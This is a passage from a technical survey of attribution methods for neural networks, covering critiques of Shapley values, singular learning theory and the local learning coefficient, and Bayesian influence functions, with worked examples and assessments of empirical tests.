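Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook they quote calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms it uses. Without additivity, one could split the credit equally among all relevant features, which would reveal almost nothing about a linear model. Shapley values, which satisfy the axiom, work well for linear models but are just as uninformative for products.

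It is also hard to decide what counts as a player. If a model outputs the product of two features, A and B, both equal to 1, each gets ½. When C, an exact copy of B, is added to the list of features, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for conditional values gives A ⅔, and B and C ⅙ each. Together the two copies receive less than B did alone, although no prediction has changed. An analyst who splits an image into finer patches, or a word into more pieces, is also choosing what counts as a player.

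### Predicting the effect of a change

Raising a feature that has a positive Shapley value can lower the output, although people often read a positive value to mean that the output would rise. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2. Because there is only one feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference, +2. But the function has its maximum at x = 1, so any change in x lowers the output. The line f(x) = 2x has the same average output, and the same output and Shapley value at x = 1, yet raising x raises its output.

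Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. Imagine a user who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to that feature near a given input, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution, and for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets this condition, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.
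- Part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include every function that behaves in one of the two described ways near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition if the described behaviour is itself piecewise linear.
- The user's rule must work for every possible model, and not just on average.

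Under these conditions, the user's true positive rate and true negative rate add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. This is because the attribution depends on the model's average output, which one can change by altering the model far from the input. For any choice of attribution and local behaviour, some model therefore has that attribution and that behaviour.

The third and fourth conditions limit what the theorem implies for trained networks. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour Shapley values describe correctly. A trained network also has to fit its data, so it is not an arbitrary function. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training might add enough structure to make attributions informative. But they also show that attributions can fail outside the worst case. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the attribution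 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For individual inputs, they tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

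This is strong evidence against one common use of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which does not follow. But the theorem does not show that the values incorrectly divide the gap between one output and the average. That division is different from the effect of changing a feature.

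They recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a classifier reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, one can change those pixels and observe the output. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations detect a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works only for narrow questions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

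### Features that no rule needs

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

One example from Huang and Marques-Silva has four binary features. The output is 1 only if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this whatever the fourth is, so the fourth is irrelevant. But it has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12. They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards.

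The calculation assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which makes the features independent, so conditional and interventional values are the same here. The fourth feature gets a positive value because the output can be 1 only when that feature is 1. When the other three features are unknown, learning that the fourth is 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge, while the logical definition depends only on which features guarantee the output.

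*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already argued that the two kinds of explanation are equally valid answers to different questions, and this seems the better reading of the example. The example refutes the assumption that a high Shapley value marks a feature the prediction needed, but "refutation" is too strong for the method as a whole. The proofs also don't establish that the problem is common. For four features, they show that at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions give an irrelevant feature some credit. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be much larger.

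### Training examples as players

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats the training examples as the players and defines v(S) as the test performance of a model trained only on S. Like influence functions, this gives each example a value. The game is better defined than the one for features, because one can train a model on any subset of the data.

But training involves chance, so v(S) varies from one run to the next. Defining v(S) as the average over many runs makes the game well defined again, though this adds training runs to a method that already needs many. To reduce the computation, Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the examples and cut each one short when further examples made little difference to performance.

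Suppose 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 80 percentage points, so the average example contributes 0.08 points, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each sampled order estimates an example's contribution as the difference between two runs, so the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging over about 310 orders reduces the noise only to 0.08 points, the size of the average contribution. Each order takes 1,000 training runs without shortcuts, for a total of about 310,000.

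The Shapley weights make this worse. They give each group size the same total weight, so a tenth of an example's value comes from models trained on less than a tenth of the data. Only one group contains all the other examples, so the comparison with that group counts as much as all the comparisons with groups of 500 combined. An unlucky training run in a heavily weighted comparison can therefore change the ranking.

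Wang and Jia (2023, *Data Banzhaf*) replaced the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which weights every subset equally. They proved that, within a broad class of rules that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise before the order of two examples can change. The calculation can also use each training run to score every example, by comparing the runs that included that example with those that did not. In the example above, about 625 runs would reduce the training noise to 0.08 points, ignoring the variation between subsets.

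The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so the shares no longer add up to the total. Unlike the Shapley value, it describes what an example adds to a model trained on about half the data, because most subsets are close to that size. With 1,000 examples, about 95% of all subsets contain between 469 and 531 of them. An extra example usually helps less at that size than in a small group, so the values are harder to distinguish from noise.

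Neither method is practical for a large language model, which developers train only once. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by treating each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and v(S) is the change in the loss on a validation example if the step used only the gradients of the examples in S. To first order, with learning rate η, that change is −η times the sum of the dot products of each of those gradients with the validation gradient. In this approximation an example adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is −η times its own dot product, and there is no need to average over subsets. A second-order version also includes curvature. An example's total is the sum of its values over all the steps. The method takes little enough computation that Wang and colleagues could apply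 it to language model pre-training.

This method removes the randomness by scoring examples for one particular training run. Like TracIn, which adds up the same gradient products, it ignores how an example's early effect would have changed later steps. The Shapley axioms hold exactly within each game, but the sum of an example's values across games does not predict the result of training without that example.

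## Singular learning theory: Bayesian asymptotics without an invertible Hessian

BIC adds a penalty of half of log n for every parameter because its derivation assumes that the likelihood curves in every direction around its maximum. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that violate this assumption. The theory is still Bayesian and describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, but it allows the best-fitting parameters to form curves or surfaces that can cross. It replaces half the parameter count in the penalty with a number called the learning coefficient.

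Researchers usually borrowed the tools in the earlier sections first and dealt with the failed assumptions later, but they chose singular learning theory because it does not assume an invertible Hessian. In a paper written as an invitation to deep learning researchers, Murfet and colleagues argue that rejecting networks on the basis of BIC involves "a serious mathematical error", because BIC does not apply to singular models. When they averaged predictions over the last two layers of some small networks, the Laplace approximation had errors at least ten times larger than those of the other methods, including sampling.

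AI safety researchers had taken up the theory by 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting and described the theory as a promising approach to alignment. The research organisation Timaeus used the theory as the basis for developmental interpretability, a programme that looks for when structures form inside a network during training. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the need for such a theory to the need for a science of steam engines during the Industrial Revolution, when engineers were trying to prevent disasters.

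### Volume and evidence

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at weights w exceeds its minimum, and let V(t) be the prior probability that K(w) is below t. With n examples, the likelihood falls off roughly as e^(−nK(w)). Weights with K(w) well below 1/n fit the data about as well as the best ones, while those with K(w) well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the evidence. The evidence is therefore roughly the best likelihood multiplied by V(1/n).

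Watanabe proved, with a theorem from algebraic geometry, that as t approaches zero

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient (no longer the damping constant of earlier sections), and m is a positive integer called its multiplicity. Setting t = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula, which Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states as

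F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random remainder that does not grow with n.

The free energy F is the negative log evidence, and Lₙ(w₀) is the average training loss at the best parameters.

The learning coefficient λ is thus the rate at which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance t decreases. If K = w² along one direction, the weights within tolerance t have |w| < √t, and the direction contributes ½ to λ. If K = w⁴, they have |w| < t^(1/4), and it contributes ¼. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. In a regular model with d parameters, K is quadratic in every direction, so λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to BIC. As with BIC, the amount of curvature affects only the remainder.

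### Two valleys that cross

In the two-weight model y = abx, with 10,000 examples, a mean squared input of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a true slope of 1 gives K = ½(ab − 1)². The weights within tolerance t form a band along the hyperbola ab = 1, with a width proportional to √t. So λ is ½ and m is 1, which gives the penalty of ½ log n, or 4.61, found earlier.

If the true slope is 0, then K = ½a²b², which is zero when either weight is zero, so the valleys are now the two axes, which cross at the origin. The weights within tolerance t satisfy |ab| < δ, where δ = √(2t). They form a cross whose arms narrow away from the origin, with width proportional to 1/|a| at distance |a| along the horizontal arm. Adding up these widths gives a logarithm. For weights between −1 and 1, the area is exactly 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)). The volume therefore shrinks like √t · log(1/t), so λ is still ½ but m is 2.

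The formula's penalty is now ½ log n − log log n, which is 4.605 − 2.220, or about 2.38. The BIC penalty is 9.21. If a and b have independent standard Gaussian priors and the least-squares slope is also 0, the exact penalty is 3.15, so BIC understates the evidence by a factor of more than 400.

When the least-squares slope was 1, the exact charge was 5.70. For the same network and prior, the charge is much smaller when the true slope is 0, so the evidence relative to the best fit is about 13 times greater. The network also leads ordinary regression, y = wx, by 4.3 to 1 at a slope of 0, whereas regression led by 1.8 to 1 at a slope of 1. The network's lead grows roughly in proportion to log n.

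*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the exact learning coefficient of any polynomial in two parameters. Exact values are rare for larger models, but they are known for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks at points where an earlier exact formula does not apply.

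### Estimating the coefficient from data

These calculations require K, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids the need for K by sampling from the posterior at a higher temperature.

If we multiply the log-likelihood by β, weights count in proportion to e^(−βnK). By the volume argument, the integral over all weights is proportional to (βn)^(−λ) when m is 1. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to β shows that the average of nK is λ/β. When β = 1/log n, this average equals the λ log n term in the free energy formula. WBIC is therefore the average total training loss over weights sampled at β = 1/log n. For 10,000 examples, the temperature 1/β is about 9.2.

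Watanabe proved that WBIC has the same leading terms as the free energy in singular models, and that it agrees with BIC in regular ones. This guarantee is asymptotic. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, found that WBIC tends to overestimate the log evidence and derived a correction that reduced the bias in experiments.

WBIC evaluates a whole model family, but safety researchers usually want to study one trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a local learning coefficient (LLC) by measuring the volume only within a small ball around the trained weights w*. They prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, though it can alter a Laplace approximation.

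To estimate the LLC, they replace the ball with a Gaussian centred on w*. This gives a local posterior, with density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where γ controls how strongly it holds the weights near w*. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss over this distribution and the loss at w*. If small random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low.

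Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. Each step moves the weights a short distance down the gradient of the negative log posterior, computed on a small batch of data, and then adds Gaussian noise. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the sampler should visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

This procedure never inverts a Hessian, but γ has a similar effect to damping. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate. The fraction nβh/(nβh + γ) is also the factor by which a damping constant of γ/(nβ) shrinks an influence estimate in that direction. Directions with very low curvature therefore count as flat even when they are not.

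A perfect sampler can also give the wrong coefficient. In the crossing-valleys example, with γ = 1 and w* at the origin, the exact average over the local posterior gives an LLC of 0.38 at n = 10,000, although the true value is ½. The multiplicity causes this error, which shrinks only as 1/log n.

### Tests with known and unknown coefficients

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the theoretical values despite the estimator's many approximations. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the theoretical value in this test was the lowest coefficient among all optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the weights tested.

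No such check exists for ordinary networks. Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Because the true LLCs are unknown, they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models.

The settings used in practice also suggest caution about the absolute size of the estimates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports chains of 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. The researchers chose the step size and nβ by searching a grid of values for a range in which the estimate stayed constant. If the sampler follows the update rule of Lau and colleagues, a direction with curvature 0.1 would reach less than half of its long-run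 variance by the end of such a chain. The estimate would then mostly reflect strongly curved directions. It could still be useful for comparing checkpoints, but it would not be the limit that defines the LLC.

### Stages of training

The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly between solutions as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss per example 0.01 lower than another, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The posterior puts most of its mass on the simpler solution until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and on the more accurate one after that.

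In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar transitions during ordinary training. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of a language model with about 3 million parameters and used plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
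|---|---|
| 0–900 | It predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads complete an induction circuit, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

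The LLC showed these boundaries without anyone specifying in advance what to look for, and the boundaries were similar in runs with other random seeds. In a second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on regression problems, statistics based on the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries. But the researchers chose the behavioural measures for each setting and looked for changes after dividing the training run, which makes some agreement easier to find. They call the results preliminary evidence of a link and do not claim to have shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour.

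Some results also do not fit the simple theory. The switch described above raises the learning coefficient, but the language model's estimated LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The regression model's fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many of its normalisation weights shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem. They also estimated the LLC throughout training, although it is defined only at a minimum.

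*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It derives a free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss, and predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC, along with measurements of how a model's internal structure responds to its data, to steer training towards one of several solutions with equal loss. Intervening in this way tests whether the geometry has any causal role more directly than observation does.

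### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images with many different functions. Most of these would do badly on new images, yet training usually finds a good one. According to the theory, a Bayesian learner will end up near weights with a low learning coefficient. This explains generalisation only if those weights compute simple functions, which depends on how the model maps weights to functions, and the theorems hold for any mapping that is smooth enough.

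Rewriting the two-weight model as y = (7 − ab)x moves the point where the valleys cross to a slope of 7, and every calculation above carries over. The evidence now favours a slope of 7 just as it favoured a slope of 0 before, although a slope of 7 is not inherently simple or likely to generalise.

Skalse's own example is less convincing. It is a polynomial with 15 weights. A reply by Daniel Murfet makes clear that the constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argued that this model prefers complicated functions such as x⁴ because their learning coefficients are lower. But each of the five polynomial coefficients adds ½ to the learning coefficient whether or not its true value is zero, provided the inputs vary enough to determine all five. The total is 5/2 for both a constant function and x⁴. Only the multiplicity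 differs, at 11 for a non-zero constant and 7 for x⁴, so the formula slightly favours the constant. Murfet also doubted the example, but agreed that one could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted.

Murfet then divided the puzzle into two questions. The general question is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all, given that BIC seems to rule it out. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, subject to questions about sample size, gradient training and the fit between model and truth. The specific question is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet said the theory is far from answering it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

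Skalse and Murfet ended up agreeing on most points. Both think the theory is more likely to be useful for understanding abrupt changes during training. Skalse accepts that low learning coefficients almost certainly go with simple functions in real networks, but maintains that the theory's mathematics does not establish this. Murfet accepts that some introductory posts led readers to believe the theory had solved the specific question. The confusion has persisted. A summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, also titled *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still states that the theory explains why networks generalise.

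Skalse's preferred explanation is that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* responds that this is itself a study of learning in singular models. The two approaches could well be compatible, but the free energy formula does not establish the tendency towards simple functions, which has to be shown for neural networks in particular.

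### Assumptions that remain

The theory still needs a large sample. Skalse also objected to the claim that the posterior will eventually concentrate where valleys cross, because the claim depends on unlimited data. The two-weight model supports this objection. With a true slope of 0, 10,000 examples and standard Gaussian priors, only about 14% of the posterior has both weights between −0.1 and 0.1. With a million examples the share is 38%, and reaching 90% would take about 10⁴⁰. Concentration is slow here because the crossing differs from the rest of the valleys only in its multiplicity. The posterior odds in favor of a region with lower λ grow faster, as a power of n.

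*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that errors at realistic sample sizes could be very large, perhaps exponentially large, in models with many parameters. It also objects that the limit requires exact singularities. If the true slope is 0.001 instead of 0, the valleys no longer quite cross, and the formula uses a multiplicity of 1. But 10,000 examples determine the slope only to within about 0.01, so the posterior still behaves as if the valleys crossed. The exact complexity penalty stays near 3.15, while the formula gives 4.61. Watanabe acknowledges the general problem in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), which notes that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network.

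The model does not have to be correct, but it must meet two conditions. First, all the best-fitting parameters must give the same probability distribution, which rules out the earlier example of two Gaussians equally far from the truth. Second, the log-likelihood ratio between the best distribution and any nearby one must have an average that is at least a fixed multiple of its average square, so that chance variation in the data does not swamp real differences between parameters. Watanabe states that the second condition holds if the model is well-specified or regular, but generally fails if it is neither. Language models are singular and almost certainly misspecified, and nobody has shown that they satisfy this condition.

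The log-likelihood must also be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. Smooth functions can closely approximate a ReLU, so Skalse considers this a minor problem unless one also relies on the limit of infinite data.

The theory describes a Bayesian posterior, while developers train a single network by gradient descent. For well-specified models, Murfet and colleagues give the expected error of a Bayesian prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, as λ/n for large n, where λ is the learning coefficient. For the single best-fitting network, the expected error is C/n. Both constants equal d/2 in regular models, but C is generally larger than λ in singular ones. Part of the benefit of a low learning coefficient therefore comes from averaging over many networks, which developers rarely do.

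*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly answers this for noisy training with small steps. It shows that, among the weights with the lowest loss, the noise pulls training from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and that the pull grows without limit as the weights approach the more singular regions. The result requires an analytic loss, and the noise in SGLD is simpler than in ordinary training.

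### How reliable the sampler is

Estimates of the LLC depend on SGLD, but the usual proofs that SGLD works do not cover this setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that these proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, in most cases a linear rate. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast. A simpler sampler that uses the full data set at each step has been proven to diverge under such growth.

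In the two-weight model, SGLD can become unstable by drifting along the valley floor. With 10,000 examples, β = 1/log n and a step size of 0.001, it is stable across the valley only where a² + b² is below about 3.7. It is stable at (1, 1), where the sum is 2, but only γ keeps it from drifting to (2, ½), where the sum is 4.25. There, each step overshoots the floor and lands further away on the other side.

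Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, using weights for which they could compute the exact LLC. Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and were better at ranking networks by their true LLC. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate weights but was accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive versions overestimated it. The bias can therefore change as training moves the weights, which matters when comparing checkpoints.

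They recommend RMSProp-SGLD, one of the adaptive versions, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size was too large on a small language model, it returned invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. No one has yet explained why any of these samplers works as well as it does. Even Watanabe's theorem does not strictly apply, because it requires a bounded region and the local posterior's Gaussian has unbounded support.

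Reliability also depends on the size of the part of the network being examined. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) obtained a stable coefficient of 147 ± 2 for one block of a small network. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, and no calibration setting fixed it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples and no Gaussian to hold the weights in place.

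*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that researchers can repeat these measurements automatically for every component and checkpoint of a model. If changes in the geometry corresponded to known mechanisms, the measurements could signal when and where a new capability was forming. But even accurate measurements cannot by themselves show which computation a change reflects, and for a pretrained language model, researchers have no independently identified mechanism to check them against.

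## Bayesian influence functions: sampling in place of Hessian inversion

Lau and colleagues sampled a local posterior to estimate a learning coefficient. The same posterior can also show which training examples shaped a network. The classical influence formula inverts a Hessian, which is usually singular in a network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with a covariance measured over many slightly different versions of the network, sampled from that posterior.

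### From one network to a distribution

Kreer and colleagues replace the single set of best-fitting weights with a distribution in which weights w have probability proportional to the prior times exp(−Σ ωᵢℓᵢ(w)). Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on training example i, and ωᵢ, normally 1, sets how much that loss counts in the sum. Let Q(w) be the quantity to explain, such as the loss on a test example, and let E[Q] be its average over the distribution. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of example i is the rate at which E[Q] changes with ωᵢ.

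Raising ωᵢ by a small amount δ multiplies the unnormalised probability of each w by about 1 − δℓᵢ(w), which changes the average of Q by −δE[Qℓᵢ]. The probabilities then no longer add up to one, and rescaling them adds back δE[Q]E[ℓᵢ]. Dividing by δ gives

dE[Q]/dωᵢ = −(E[Qℓᵢ] − E[Q]E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, Q).

If the test loss tends to be low wherever the training example's loss is low, their covariance is positive, so giving the example more weight lowers the average test loss. The derivation requires the averages to exist and change smoothly with ωᵢ, but not a convex loss, a minimum, a large sample or a correct model.

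Suppose the distribution consists of two equally likely networks. The training example's loss is 1 on the first and 3 on the second, and the test loss is 2 on the first and 6 on the second. The covariance is 2, so the formula predicts that deleting the example, which lowers ωᵢ from 1 to 0, will raise the average test loss from 4 to 6. The true value after deletion is 5.52. The derivative is exact at ωᵢ = 1, but using it to predict a deletion assumes that the average test loss changes linearly with ωᵢ, as the classical method does. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) gives the next term of the expansion, which averages a product of three deviations from the mean instead of two.

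The covariance formula is much older than its use on networks, and Iba credits papers on Bayesian sensitivity analysis going back to 1996. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, use it to estimate how much a posterior average would vary from one sample to another. The width of the posterior does not measure this when the model is wrong. They prove that their estimate converges to the right value when the number of parameters is fixed. They argue that it generally does not when the number of parameters grows with the data, though it can remain a good approximation. Kreer and colleagues credit both papers and add a version for a single trained network and a way to compute it for large ones.

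In the two-weight model y = abx, moving along the valley where ab is constant changes neither the training example's loss nor the test loss, so the flat direction that made the Hessian singular adds nothing to the covariance. With plentiful data, the posterior for the slope ab is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/(nS). The BIF of an example on the slope is then −g/(nS), as in ordinary regression, where g is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the slope.

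### Staying near the trained weights

To study one trained network, Kreer and colleagues apply the formula to the local posterior, which replaces the prior with a Gaussian of precision γ around the trained weights. They sample from it using SGLD's noisy gradient steps, and at each draw they record the network's loss on every training and test example of interest. The influence score between two examples is the negative covariance of their losses across the draws. *Daunce* (2025) also uses a covariance of losses, but gets its networks by continuing training on randomly perturbed objectives.

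The Gaussian plays the part of damping. If the model is regular and the trained weights are at a minimum, the local posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Replacing ℓᵢ and Q by their linear approximations, with gradients gᵢ and g_Q, gives

BIF ≈ −g_Qᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹gᵢ,

which is the damped influence formula. Kreer and colleagues also derive a second term from the curvature of ℓᵢ and Q. It shrinks like 1/n², compared with 1/n for the first. Their expansion treats the posterior as exactly Gaussian, however, and departures from that shape contribute terms of the same order as the second one.

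For singular models, Kreer and colleagues have no theorem connecting the BIF to retraining. They expect the two to agree if training by stochastic gradient descent resembles sampling from a posterior, which is a hypothesis. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence as a change in the distribution of trained models. Under that definition, the BIF estimates a shift in the mean of one particular distribution.

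The BIF is defined at any weights, so one can compute it for a network that stopped training early, but the sampler may move away from that network. In the two-weight run that stopped at ab = 0.3, short of the best slope of 1, the correct multiplier for g was −1. As in the previous section, β is the inverse temperature and γ/(nβ) corresponds to a damping constant. With γ/(nβ) = 0.01 and a low temperature, the BIF gives a multiplier of about −1, but the samples gather around a slope of 1, so the score describes a network that has almost finished training. With γ/(nβ) = 50, the samples stay near a slope of 0.31, but the multiplier is only −0.012.

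*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses this freedom to measure influence throughout training. It tests a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants, starting with the broadest distinctions. Training on "dog" helps the network learn "sparrow" while the network is separating animals from plants, but hurts once it is separating mammals from birds. Retraining with one example left out at a time gave a similar pattern. In another test, removing an example for only a short period changed the loss most when that period was at the peak of the example's BIF. This is good evidence that the scores can identify when an example matters, although the network is far simpler than a language model.

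### Retraining on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues test the BIF with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This involves retraining the network on many random subsets of the data and predicting each retrained network's loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. They mainly compare the BIF with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models.

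Kreer and colleagues used a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights and 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. They retrained the network 100 times, used all 10,000 test images as queries, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The BIF roughly matched EK-FAC, scoring slightly lower when they drew the subsets from a large part of the data and higher when they drew them from a small part. Both methods beat plain gradient similarity and TRAK, which compares randomly projected gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

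Kreer and colleagues suggest that the BIF may do better on small subsets because it captures more than second-order curvature, but they cannot rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or a more mundane difference. The scores also varied substantially between seeds, rising and falling together across methods. They conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

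*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how randomness in retraining lowers the LDS. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with a different set-up, the variance between repeated runs on one subset was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. With one run per subset, that much noise would reduce an ordinary (Pearson) correlation to 47% of its noise-free value. Such noise lowers every method's score, so it cannot explain why one method beats another, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

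Two features of the design also make the scores hard to interpret. First, Kreer and colleagues computed influence for a network trained for eight epochs but trained the comparison networks for only one. Second, the usual LDS ranks the subsets separately for each test image, whereas their formula ranks the test images within each subset. If their code follows the formula, part of a method's score could come just from distinguishing hard images from easy ones.

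### Accuracy and speed on language models

The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the BIF, even with the best sampler settings from a wide search. Gradient similarity thus predicted retraining better than the BIF in this test, although it ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's lower score to difficulties with sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap.

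The BIF and EK-FAC were compared for speed on larger Pythia models by scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries, with 2,000 draws for the BIF. For the largest models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF was about two orders of magnitude faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC first has to estimate and factor its curvature matrices, a step the BIF doesn't need. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, these matrices took up 41 GiB of disk space. The BIF's draws also give the influence of every training token on every query token.

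Retraining these models would have taken too much compute, so the speed comparison doesn't include a check of accuracy. The sampler settings also differed from those in the Pythia-14M test. The BIF's speed advantage also depends on scoring few examples, because every draw requires running the model on all of them. With 2,000 draws, scoring 418 sequences takes 836,000 forward passes, and scoring a million training sequences would take 2 billion. EK-FAC instead reuses its initial computation for every later score. The BIF therefore suits a detailed study of a few examples better than a search of a pre-training corpus.

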